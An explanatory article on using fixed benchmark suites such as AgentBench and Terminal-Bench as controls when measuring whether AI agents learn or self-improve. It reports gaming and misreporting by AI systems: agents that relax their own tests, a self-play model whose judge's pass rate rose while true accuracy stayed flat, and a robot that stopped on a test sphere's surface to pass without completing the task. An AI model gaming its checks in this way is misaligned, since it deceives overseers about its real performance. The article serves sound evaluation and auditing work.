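# Fixed multi-domain benchmarks as controls for measuring whether an AI agent improves over time

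## What it means for an AI agent to improve, and what each claim has to show

In current usage, an AI agent is a language model that acts. On its own, a language model turns text into more text. Engineers make it an agent by wrapping it in software that gives it a goal, offers it tools such as a command line or a web browser, runs the tool calls it writes, and feeds the results back as text until the model stops or hits a limit. This software, called the harness, comprises the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the model. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and a poor result can come from either.

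An evaluation gives the agent tasks, each with a defined starting point and a test of success. One run through a task, from the opening instruction to the last action, is an episode. An episode that counts as a measurement is a trial. Because a model's output varies from run to run, careful evaluators run several trials of each task. A grader decides whether each trial succeeded. In Anthropic's example of an agent booking a flight, success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database, not on whether the agent says it booked the flight. A benchmark score is usually an average over all the tasks, so an agent that solves 35 of 50 tasks scores 70%.

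*AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 language models as agents in eight environments, including operating systems, databases, games and web browsing. A fixed multi-domain suite like this keeps the same tasks, environments and scoring, and it scores each task independently of the one before. The result is a score for one agent at one point in time.

Many claims about agents now concern change over time. In May 2026 Anthropic gave its hosted agents a feature called "dreaming", in which they review past work and store useful memories so that they can "identify recurring mistakes and improve over time", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists the feature as a research preview. Researchers go further and write about recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements help it improve further. In *Auditing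 the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched the preprint server arXiv for that phrase and close variants on October 17, 2026. They found 173 records, of which 153 were from 2026, including 55 from the first seventeen days of October.

### What changes when an agent changes

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professional assignments, has a compact notation for a changing agent. At stage n the agent is a pair (θₙ, sₙ). Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and s for its persistent state: whatever the agent keeps from one task to the next outside the weights, such as memories, skills or notes. Experience e, which includes transcripts, tool results and feedback, goes into an update rule U, and a new pair comes out:

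(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the execution state, X, which is the agent's working memory for the current task. The agent typically discards it when the task ends. With θ, s and X, we can distinguish four things that people call improvement.

When an agent fails a task, receives an error message or a reviewer's comments, and tries again with more success, only X has to change. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots, states that "[o]rdinary episode retry is not self-improvement". A retry can still raise scores considerably. In *Continual Learning Exam*, one revision after diagnostic feedback raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of harness and model. But the agents could keep notes between tasks in both conditions, so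 the 5.3 points measure the effect of the feedback and the extra submission, plus whatever followed from them, rather than the contribution of memory.

Retained memories and skills change s but not θ. If an agent discovers that a database stores prices in cents, writes this down and looks it up a week later, it has changed its persistent state. A skill is a routine the agent saves and calls again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets out four gates that a stored experience has to pass: the record must survive, the agent must be able to find it, the agent must use it, and the use must affect the result. A growing archive of transcripts shows only that the records survive.

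An agent may also rewrite its harness code by changing a prompt template, adding a tool, or editing the logic that decides when to stop. The edited code carries over to later tasks, so it also belongs to s. It can have a wider effect than a note because it may change how the model receives every later task. Ren and colleagues describe such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model itself.

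Finally, training the agent on its own episodes, or on judgments about them, updates its weights, θ. This takes more computation and time, and it affects the model's behavior as a whole. The change is also harder to inspect, because a developer can't find and delete a wrong lesson in the weights the way they could delete a wrong entry in a memory file.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an update as self-evolution only if the agent's experience drives it and it has a lasting effect on how the agent chooses its actions. A retry that has no such lasting effect does not count.

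The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of description, however. Suppose an agent leaves a folder of scripts on the machine where it works, and its next task runs on the same machine. The agent has learned something if the folder counts as part of the agent, but if the folder counts as part of the environment, the environment has become easier. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the general point that whether a change in behavior counts as learning depends on which changing state is included in the description of the agent. An evaluator should therefore write down what s contains before the experiment starts.

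Chen and colleagues sort changes differently, by what they act on. A task-local correction affects only the current answer or course of action. A persistent change alters weights, prompts, memory, tools, skills or harness code that later tasks will use. A structural change alters the improver, the part of a self-modifying system that proposes and makes changes to the agent. A criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. One system can make several of these changes at once. For example, if an agent rewrites a harness file that contains the instructions for proposing the next rewrite, the change is both persistent and structural. Criterion changes deserve the most suspicion, because an agent that relaxes its own tests will score higher on them without performing any better.

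None of these labels implies that the agent got better. *RecurSciBench* (2026) compared four agent systems for data-driven science before and after they modified themselves, using the same 20 test tasks. All 24 modified versions had "evolved" in the common usage, but half performed worse overall than their starting points. Overall changes ranged from a 3.34% loss to a 2.62% gain. One system improved in all six of its versions and another declined in all six. Every version, including those that improved overall, did worse than its starting point on at least 8 of the 20 tasks.

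### Why one score cannot show learning

Suppose agent A scores 70 on a fixed suite in both January and June, while agent B improves from 30 to 45. A single test in either month would rank A first, and for many purposes that is the right ranking, because A gets more work done. But A's scores show no learning, while B may have learned a lot. B's June score alone can't show this, because an agent that had always scored 45 would have the same score.

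Real systems can also be fairly close on learning but far apart on level of performance. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) ran each system through series of related problems in two modes, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They measured learning as the difference between the two, as a fraction of the improvement open to that system. They measured level separately, against a baseline common to all systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a notepad it could update as it went, scored 18.2% on learning and 3.5% on level. The same model with its whole past conversation in view scored 25.4% on learning and 22.3% on level.

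Two scores are not enough to explain B's 15-point gain. The gain may come from B's memory, but it may also come from easier tasks in June, a new version of the model behind the same product name, more attempts per task, or luck. To choose among these explanations, an experimenter needs a control, which is a comparison case that matches the case under test in every condition except the one being studied. In a drug trial, the control is the group that takes the placebo. For B, it is a frozen agent with the same model and starting harness that carries nothing over between tasks.

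The gain is the learning agent's score minus the frozen agent's score on the same tasks. If the frozen version of B scores 31 on the June test, the gain is 14 points, and experience is a good candidate for the cause. If the frozen version scores 43, the gain is 2 points, and most of B's rise had nothing to do with what B remembered.

A fixed suite could supply the other half of the control by holding the measuring instrument constant, as the frozen agent holds the agent constant. If the tasks, environments and scoring rules are the same in June as in January, easier tasks cannot explain a rise in scores. Product teams already rely on this. Anthropic notes that a static bank of tasks gives a team baselines and regression tests with little extra work, because the team can track error rates, speed and cost per task across versions of an agent.

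A fixed suite is only a candidate control because all it does is keep the tasks the same. *Continual Learning Exam* argues that scores on independent tasks measure how well an agent solves problems, but not how its performance changes as it keeps learning. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) raises a related objection about programs that tune agents automatically. A one-shot score can show that such a program improved an agent on the tasks it had to work with, but not whether the improvement survives when new tasks arrive or whether the next round of tuning undoes it. Both objections are right about a single run of a suite. They are weaker when the same suite is run repeatedly with a frozen agent for comparison, though even then the tasks must contain something that experience could help with.

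### The development signal and the audit

Most self-improving agents work in a loop. The improver proposes a change, something scores the changed agent, and the loop keeps or discards the change. Chen and colleagues call the information that guides these choices the development signal. It can be a unit test, the outcome in a simulated environment, a reference answer, another model's evaluation, or the agent's evaluation of its own work. An audit measures the claimed improvement separately, and its results don't guide those choices.

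An audit must use held-out tasks and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the judge used during development. Tasks are held out if nobody has used them to select changes, tune settings or choose among checkpoints (saved copies of the agent from different points in its history). If new questions are graded by the same model that was used during development, the audit meets the first requirement but may not meet the second.

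Cases that Chen and colleagues collected show the need for both. In a self-play study, a model trained against its own judge, and the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy against hidden correct answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so using a different model as grader does not guarantee correct grading. In a robotics study, the loop accepted changes over 123 rounds. Each change had passed replays and fresh trials, but the robot never completed the target task. The test for a reaching movement used a sphere around the goal, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

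Usually the disagreement between development and held-out scores is less dramatic. A coding agent called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution. On two held-out benchmarks, the same evolved harness gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. That is a real improvement, but reporting only the development score would have put it at 42.4 points. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the ratio between these gains is only a rough measure of the inflation. Some inflation is expected even without a flawed judge, because a loop that keeps variants that scored well by luck can show rising development scores without improving the agent.

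*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) uses a clean design. Before the test begins, it freezes the skills the agent has written, so the agent cannot keep adapting to the test tasks. It also pairs the development scores at successive checkpoints with results on held-out tasks, so readers can check whether the two rise and fall together.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

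"The agent improves itself" can mean at least five things, and Chen and colleagues attach a different experiment to each.

The most modest claim is that the final agent is better than the initial one. To support it, researchers compare the two on held-out tasks, using an independent grader and giving both the same budget at test time. Neither a long list of accepted changes nor a rise in the development score is evidence for this claim.

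Accumulation means that gains build up over rounds. Showing it requires an audited score at each retained round on the same audit set, which makes a fixed suite a natural fit. A final audit alone is not enough, because an agent that gained ten points in the first round and nothing in the next nine shows the same total gain as one that gained a point in every round. Only the second pattern gives a reason to keep the loop running.

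An improvement process is repeatable if restarting the whole loop from the same point produces a gain again. To show this, researchers need to run the loop at least twice in total, audit each result, and report how much the results vary. Testing one finished agent several times shows how steady its score is, but not whether the run that produced it was a fluke. Two runs are the bare minimum, since they can show that the gain recurred but not how reliably it does.

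To claim recursive self-improvement is to claim that a system has become better at making improvements. A better agent is not enough to establish this. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) observes that a successor can score higher because it has accumulated experience or started from a stronger system, even if the improvement mechanism is no better. The evidence has to come from a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver work on the same starting system with the same budget. Some researchers claim less. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a model repeatedly revises a package of robot skills while its own weights, prompts and tools stay fixed, and the paper leaves improvement of the improver to future work.

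Compounding is a still stronger claim, because it means that each improvement in the improver is larger than the last, so the advantage grows. Showing this requires a series of swap tests over a stated horizon, along with the total cost. A few good rounds or a development curve that bends upward are not enough. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* uses the word differently, to mean that later updates build on earlier ones instead of replacing them, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues call accumulation.

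The five claims don't build on one another in order. A process can reliably produce a better agent by the end without improving it in every round. An improver can get better while the agent's gains shrink because the agent is approaching the maximum score. A loop whose improver never changes can still satisfy the claims about product, accumulation and repeatability, and many useful systems work this way. A company that wants its agent to handle more support tickets this quarter than last doesn't need recursion, and it only has to give its customers evidence for the product claim.

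### How often researchers supply that evidence

Chen and colleagues removed surveys, position papers, pure theory, and benchmark papers that did not run an improving system of their own from their 173 records. They kept studies in which researchers built and ran an improvement loop and claimed improvement, including studies whose loops failed. That left 114 studies, and in 90 of them the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving.

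A language-model assistant read each paper in full and proposed codes for 30 items, with pointers to the supporting passages. A human coder who had not seen those codes then coded a random sample of 30 papers, 29 of which stayed in the final set. The two disagreed on 177 of the 900 codes. A third reader settled every disagreement without knowing which code came from which source, and sided with the human 174 times. For most of the remaining studies, nobody checked the individual codes by hand, apart from a separate human review of the improver comparisons, which is a reason to read the main figures alongside those from the sample.

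| What the researchers reported | 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving | 29 studies in the human-coded sample |
|---|---|---|
| Product evaluation beyond the development tasks, broadly defined | 90% | 83% |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
| A comparison at a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| Two or more audited reruns of the full loop | 22% | 14% |

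The sample includes studies that claim the label for their own system and a few that mention it only as motivation. Of the 22 that claim it, 45% evaluated on tasks they had not used for selection, and 14% audited two or more reruns.

The 90% figure is generous because it includes 27 studies with incomplete or unclear separation. Of these, 14 also used their evaluation tasks for selection (for instance, to pick the best checkpoint), 5 held out only part of the headline result, and 8 did not state how the evaluation tasks related to the loop. The 60% figure is probably too high as well. The figure for all eligible studies is 64% outside the human-coded sample and 41% inside it, and Chen and colleagues conclude that their census overstates how independent these evaluations are. The sample has only 29 papers, so the 41% is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 26% to 59%. The figure for reruns is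 low whichever column is used. In 73% of the 90 studies, the researchers ran the loop once or did not state how often they ran it.

Of the 45 studies that claim accumulating gains, 27 audited across rounds or checkpoints, while 14 had neither such audits nor audited reruns. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 offer some related comparison, but only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget. Reruns are scarce partly because they are expensive, since each one may involve training models or running many episodes. Expense is a weaker excuse for the lack of matched improver comparisons, because most of the researchers chose to pay for an experiment that answers a different question.

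A census of papers can count only what the papers report, and a phrase search misses similar work described in other terms. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same codes to 20 established works that another survey had picked as representative, 18 of them from outside their search. Nine of the 20 evaluated on tasks that had not been used for selection, and five audited two or more reruns.

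## Choosing a fixed suite and knowing what it covers

A fixed suite can serve as a control only if the evaluator knows what goes into its score. AgentBench is a good suite to examine because its developers documented every environment, including the prompts, and three years of use have shown how much a supposedly fixed suite can change.

### The eight environments

*AgentBench* has 1,091 test tasks, spread unevenly over eight environments.

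| Environment | Example task | Actions | Metric | Test tasks | Average score of the first 27 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Make all files in a directory read-only except one's own | Any bash command; submit an answer | Success rate | 144 | 10.8 |
| Database | Total the medals won by the United States in an Olympic table | Any SQL statement; submit an answer | Success rate | 300 | 13.0 |
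| Knowledge graph | Find cyclones that resemble Hurricane Marie and hit eastern North America | Seven query tools | F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers | 150 | 13.9 |
| Card game | Beat an opponent with a team of four fish | Pick a fish, an attack and a target; guess the opponent's hidden fish | 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate | 20 | 12.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Explain why a man killed himself after eating turtle soup | Yes-or-no questions | Share of key plot points found | 50 | 3.5 |
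| Household tasks | Clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop | A list of moves such as "go to", "open" and "take" | Success rate | 50 | 13.0 |
| Web shopping | Buy a redwood-colored queen-size bedspread set for under $70 | Search; click | Match between the request and the product bought | 200 | 30.7 |
| Web browsing | Find a recent, popular forum post and upvote it | Pick a page element; click, type or select | Share of steps correct | 177 | 11.6 |

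The developers group the operating system, database and knowledge graph environments under code, the card game, puzzles and household tasks under games, and the remaining two under web. These labels are loose. An agent in the knowledge graph environment writes no code and only calls ready-made tools that query Freebase, a database of facts. The household tasks count as a game only because they come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The code group has 594 tasks and the games group has 120, so pooling all tasks would mostly measure code and web. The paper's appendix describes larger pools for some environments, such as 500 shopping instructions and 134 household problems, so anyone who publishes a score should state which tasks it covers.

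Differences in grading matter more than the labels. After an operating system task, scripts inspect the machine, and the agent passes only if every script exits without an error. For tasks that insert or update database rows, the grader compares a hash of the agent's table with a hash of the correct one. Both methods let the agent take any route to the right result. But in web browsing, the agent sees saved snapshots of pages, and a step counts only if the agent chooses the same element and operation as the person who recorded the task. An agent that learned a shortcut through a website would lose points for using it. The developers scored individual steps because even the best models of 2023 completed fewer than 10% of whole browsing tasks.

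In the puzzles, another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, plays the host. It answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" and judges which plot points the agent has found. This environment stays fixed only as long as evaluators can run the same version of that model.

### How a run ends

*AgentBench* sorts runs by five kinds of ending:

- **Complete:** the task ends normally, whether or not the answer is right.
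- **Context limit exceeded:** the conversation outgrows what the model can read at once.
- **Invalid format:** the agent's reply does not follow the required layout.
- **Invalid action:** the layout is right, but the environment does not offer the chosen action.
- **Task limit exceeded:** the agent runs out of turns or keeps repeating itself.

Across the first 27 models, 75.0% of operating system runs were completed, but the average success rate was only 10.8%, so most completed runs were wrong. In other environments, many runs ended before completion. Invalid formats ended 53.3% of database runs, invalid actions ended 64.1% of household runs, and 82.5% of puzzle runs reached the task limit.

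Anyone measuring learning should keep these counts. The database environment fails an agent at its first badly formatted reply. A frozen agent that tends to make this mistake is as likely to make it on task 300 as on task 1, whereas a learning agent can record the formatting rule and stop making it. The learning agent would have improved, but mostly at following AgentBench's format and hardly at all at using databases. If its extra successes coincide with a drop in invalid formats, the evaluator has reason to check whether better formatting explains them.

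The developers gave each model one attempt per task. They used a simple prompt to tell the model to reason before acting, and set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. They left out repeated attempts and more elaborate strategies because a single pass is the cheapest and most common way to deploy an agent. This is a sensible default for a frozen agent, since it rules out learning from a failed first try. But one run per task doesn't show how much a score varies between runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRL*, later ran each model four times on five of the environments. For commercial and open models they had not trained, the standard deviations ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 points.

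Another default can distort a comparison between agents with and without memory. When a conversation passes about 3,500 tokens (word fragments), AgentBench's original toolkit keeps the opening message and drops the oldest turns after it. If a learning agent's notes are in the opening message, they take up part of that limit, so in a long episode the agent sees less of its current task than the frozen agent does. An evaluator using a modern model should raise the limit for both agents.

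### What the overall score hides

Web shopping scores are usually much higher than the others, so they would dominate a plain average. The developers therefore divide each environment's score by the average of the models they first tested, and then take the mean of the eight results:

overall score = (1/8) × Σᵢ (scoreᵢ / averageᵢ)

If an agent gains 10.8 points on operating system tasks, where the average is also 10.8, its overall score rises by 10.8 / 10.8 / 8 = 0.125. The same gain adds only about 0.044 on web shopping, where the average is 30.7, but 0.386 on the puzzles, where the average is 3.5. A perfect agent would score about 10.1 overall, with 3.57 of that coming from the 50 puzzles.

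The developers kept these divisors fixed for later studies, which is right for a control. If they recalculated the averages with every new batch of models, an agent's score could fall even if neither the agent nor the tasks had changed. Fixed divisors also make the overall gain easy to break down, because it is a weighted sum of the gains in the eight environments.

The weights, however, reflect what the models of 2023 found difficult and are unrelated to what a learning agent is supposed to learn. A rise of 0.125 in the overall score could mean a gain of 10.8 points on operating systems, 30.7 on shopping or 3.5 on puzzles. Gains and losses can also cancel out, so an agent that gains 3.5 points on puzzles but loses 13 on household tasks shows no overall change, although it may have forgotten a good deal.

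An overall score can rise while performance in some domains falls, as happened between two generations of Claude. In the version of *AgentBench* presented at a conference in 2024, Claude 3 Opus scores 3.11 overall and the older Claude 2 scores 2.49. But Claude 3 Opus did worse in three of the eight environments, including web shopping, where it scored 27.9 and Claude 2 scored 61.4. If these had been two checkpoints of one learning agent, the overall score would have shown only improvement. An evaluator should report the change in each domain separately, and add a combined score only if its weights were chosen before the experiment.

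### AgentBench since 2023

In the original results, GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 4.01, and the best score in six environments, including 78% on household tasks. Commercial models averaged 2.15 and open models 0.51. The 2024 version cut the browsing test from 177 tasks to 100, reducing the total to 1,014, and added Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4. It also included the test set, which was originally withheld, so later models may have been trained on the answers.

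*AgentRL*, by a group that includes several of AgentBench's original developers, made a larger revision. It drops the card game, the puzzles and web browsing. In the five remaining environments the model acts through function calls (structured requests that name a tool and its inputs), and the overall score is a plain average of success rates. On this version GPT-5 averaged 52.2% and Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking, 58.2%. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, rose from 37.2% to 70.4% after Zhang and colleagues trained it in the same five environments. Its lead over GPT-5 is therefore evidence about training on these kinds of task, and only weak evidence about which model is the better general agent. None of these percentages can be compared with GPT-4's score of 4.01.

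As of April 2026, the top entries on Steel's *AgentBench leaderboard*, a third-party tracker, were still the models that Zhang and colleagues had trained. Researchers still use the suite, but often only parts of it. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used six of the suite's environments to test whether agents depend on the exact names of actions. ALFWorld and the web shopping simulator, WebShop, are reused most. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) includes both among its five benchmarks, and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) trains and tests agents on both. *ReSkill* (2026) rebuilds WebShop from a different product dataset because of licensing concerns.

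The same model can get very different scores on tests that are all called ALFWorld. *Depth Before Breadth* lists GPT-4o at 48.0%, a figure from earlier work, while Zhang and colleagues measured 28.3%. Gu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on two versions, and it scored 60% on AgentBench's version and 45.5% on the one in AgentGym, another collection of environments. Differences in task samples, prompts and action formats could each explain part of these gaps, so a published score cannot replace a frozen agent that the evaluator runs in the same setup as the learning agent. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also date from August 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since, so their scores probably understate what a frozen agent would achieve on AgentBench today.

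### Suites that cover the same ground now

Nobody has replaced AgentBench with one suite of the same breadth. Evaluators instead have stronger suites for most of its domains.

The main suite for command-line work is Terminal-Bench. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, with 89 tasks that each have their own environment, a human-written solution and tests. The best agents then scored below 65%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that within a year, agents had solved every task in the corrected version at least once. Version 3.0 has harder tasks from seven domains, with outputs ranging from database snapshots to formal proofs and musical scores. When the Terminal-Bench team ran the same models on both versions, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on 2.1 and 33.8% on 3.0.

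Every suite has tasks that contain mistakes, and correcting them changes scores. The Terminal-Bench team has also been open about this problem. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that one agent's score rose by 12.1% with the release of version 2.1, although the agent hadn't changed. Since version 4.0, a change in the first digit of the version number has meant that users must rerun the agents. A change in the second means they only need to regrade saved results, and a change in the third means the old scores stand. Version 4.0 also removed eight tasks, two of them because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. Removing tasks that agents have mastered is good practice for a leaderboard, but it would ruin a measurement over time, so an evaluator has to keep the same version until the experiment is over.

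OSWorld tests agents on a desktop computer. Its corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks, or 361 without those that need Google Drive, and the benchmark's maintainers run the agents under consistent settings, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*. The top score on the board reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* is well above the human baseline, which gentic.news gives as 72.4%. OSWorld 2.0 is harder and has two scores, one that gives partial credit and one that counts only completed tasks. Steel lists an agent from the company Simular at 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without. Partial credit can reveal progress on tasks that an agent doesn't finish, while the strict score is closer to what a user cares about.

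In the SWE-bench family, the agent repairs faults in real software projects, and a repair counts if it passes the projects' tests. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, are close to the ceiling. Digital Applied (2026) points out that 99 of the 100 scores on one popular leaderboard came from the companies that built the models. SWE-bench Pro is harder, and differences in harness complicate every comparison on it. Scale AI runs all models in one shared harness, and its best result is 28 points below the best vendor-reported result, according to figures collected by the vendor Morph. Those two results come from different models, so the harness does not account for the whole difference. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the same model, GPT-5.5, scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 78.2% in Terminal-Bench's own.

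| Suite | Domain | Tasks | Grading | Best reported score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command line | 89 | Tests on the result | 87.4%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Snorkel AI |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Command line, seven fields | 74 | Tests in a separate container | 34.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol (at release, 2026) | Terminal-Bench |
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop | 369 | Scripts check the final state | 90.2%, Intelligence-Indeed Agent (August 2026) | Yutori |
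| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop, longer tasks | – | Partial credit or all-or-nothing | 77.9% partial, 41.7% strict, Claude Fable 5.1 on modified tasks | Steel |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 500 | Project tests | 95.0%, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Digital Applied |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | Software repair | 731 | Project tests | 61.5% in a shared harness, Muse Spark 1.1; 89.9% from a vendor, Claude Opus 5.5 | Morph |

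For web browsing, Steel tracks WebArena, where the leading agent scores 74.3%, and WebVoyager, where the leader's 98.5% leaves almost no room to measure improvement. Other suites cover office and service work, which AgentBench barely touched. AppWorld gives an agent nine simulated everyday apps, such as e-mail and payments, then checks their databases, including for unrequested changes. In tau2-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company while a language model plays the customer. The simulated customer is part of the environment, so an evaluator has to pin its version, as with AgentBench's puzzle host. EnterpriseOps-Gym, listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, spans eight business domains and also grades the final state of the databases. Of the current suites, it is the closest to AgentBench's multi-domain design, although it covers only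 business settings.

An evaluator who wants more variety can combine tasks from several suites. Terminal-Bench's *News* records the launch of a dataset registry in July 2025 and of Harbor, a package for running and optimizing agents, that November. Harbor fetches a named version of a suite and runs a chosen agent on it with one command, so an evaluator can use the same harness for every suite. AgentGym provides a common interface to simulated environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop, mazes and a science simulator. The scores are still on different scales, though, so ten points of partial credit on a desktop suite are not equivalent to ten points of passed software tests. Evaluators therefore need to report results by domain for a combined suite even more than for AgentBench.

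### Choosing for a learning experiment

The learning claim should decide which domains go in. At least one should be near the agent's experience, where the claim predicts a gain, and at least one should be far from it, where the claim predicts little or none. Judging which domain is near is harder than it looks. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in a single environment each and then tested every copy in all five. Success rates in percent, for the untrained model and three of the copies, were:

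| Training | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Database only | 0.2 | 73.9 | 26.2 | 43.1 | 16.0 |
| Operating system only | 5.7 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 39.8 | 22.0 |
| Web shopping only | 0.0 | 57.9 | 30.7 | 40.1 | 60.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on one task transfers poorly. Their results support this for household tasks and the knowledge graph, where all three copies got worse. But training on web shopping raised the operating system score by 14.1 points, slightly more than the 13.8 points gained by training on operating system tasks. Web shopping is unlikely to have taught the model Linux. It may have taught something general, such as how to make valid function calls, which would help wherever bad calls had been the obstacle. If the evaluator had tested only the operating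 system copy on operating system tasks, its gain would have looked like growing expertise in operating systems. Testing on the far domains reveals both this kind of general improvement and losses elsewhere. These results come from changes to a model's weights, and an agent that only keeps notes may show a different pattern.

Each domain also needs headroom, the distance between the frozen agent's score and the highest possible score. With Claude Fable 5 as the frozen agent, Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaves 16.2 points to gain and version 3.0 leaves 66.2. Too much headroom can be a problem, because an agent that fails almost everything has few successes to learn from. A score near zero may also come from a fault in the setup. In Gu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini scored 0 on web browsing, where GPT-4 had scored 29.0 in 2023. A mismatch between the model's replies and the expected format is a likelier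 cause than a decline in ability. A short pilot with the frozen agent will catch such cases. Domains where that agent scores near the middle of the scale are good choices.

Scoring should be automatic, and checking the final state usually works best because a learning agent gets credit when it finds a better way to do the task. The agent should also have no access to the grader. Terminal-Bench 3.0 copies the agent's finished work into a separate container and runs the tests there. This blocks many ways of tampering with the tests and lets the evaluator regrade old checkpoints if someone later finds a mistake in a test.

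Every task has to start from the same state, regardless of what happened in the previous task. AgentBench does this for operating system tasks by opening a fresh container each time. The learning agent's memory must survive that reset, so it should be stored in a defined place outside the container, and nothing else should carry over. Access to the open internet weakens any reset. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, nine tasks changed after release because they relied on outside software or data that had changed.

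Measuring learning takes many runs, so the cost of a single run limits every other choice. One pass through AgentBench's original test set takes about 13,000 model calls. Testing ten checkpoints three times each, plus three runs of the frozen agent, makes 33 passes and about 430,000 calls. A full run of OSWorld 2.0 with the fairly cheap Qwen 3.7-Plus costs about $412, according to Steel's *OSWorld 2.0*, so 33 passes would cost roughly $13,600. A weaker model can also need more tokens than a stronger one. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

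Time can be the tighter limit. A frozen agent can work on hundreds of tasks at once, because none depends on another, but an agent that learns from each task has to do them in sequence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. At that rate, a sequence of 100 learning tasks takes almost three days, and each repetition takes as long again unless separate copies of the agent run in parallel.

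## Checking that the suite still measures ability

A suite's scores can fail to reflect ability even when it covers the right domains and leaves enough headroom. A task may be broken, its answer may be online, or an agent may have found a way to pass without doing the work.

The harm a fault does to a learning experiment depends on whether it affects both agents equally. The gain is the difference between the two agents' scores, so if a faulty test fails both agents on the same five tasks, the failures cancel out, though the learning agent still can't show improvement on those tasks. But if a fault helps only the agent with a memory, the extra points increase the gain and look like learning.

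### Ceilings and broken tasks

Near a benchmark's maximum score, large differences in ability produce small differences in score. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.9 points above Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 12.7 points above it on the harder version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. An agent that improved by as much as the two models differ would gain only 4.9 points on version 2.1, less than an agent's score can vary between reruns. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) lists three runs of one agent on version 2.1 within four days, in which the agent solved 84, then 82, then 79 of the 89 tasks, a range of 5.6 points. If that agent had kept a memory between runs, the decline would have looked like forgetting.

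Broken tasks are harder to spot than a ceiling. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had people and language models review the tasks before release, and tried to cheat the tests. Users still filed more than 50 defect reports within months. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that followed and the repair of 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the instructions didn't match the tests. Twelve depended on outside software or data that had changed since release, and eight had too little time, memory or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

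A mismatch between instructions and tests can look like improvement. Suppose a test requires a file layout that the instructions never mention. A frozen agent fails whenever it guesses wrong. A learning agent that sees the test results can work out the layout, write it down and pass next time, but it has learned only a quirk of the test. If the test rejects every valid solution, the suite appears to leave more room for improvement than it does. In the Terminal-Bench audit, five tasks went from pass rates of at most 15% to more than 50% after repairs mainly to their graders. Agents had often been solving these tasks without getting credit.

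Faulty graders can also inflate pass rates. On one task, a broken build had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, and it accepted wrong outputs. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. Across the 28 tasks, pass rates rose on 17, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one, though some of the small changes are probably noise.

### Answers in the training data or online

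If a model's training data included a suite's answers, this contamination raises the frozen agent's score as well as the learning agent's, because both use the same model. It leaves less room for the learning agent's score to rise, so it mostly hides improvement. Contamination can also look like improvement if the learning agent updates its weights on data that contains the test tasks. Both problems are possible with AgentBench because its test set is public.

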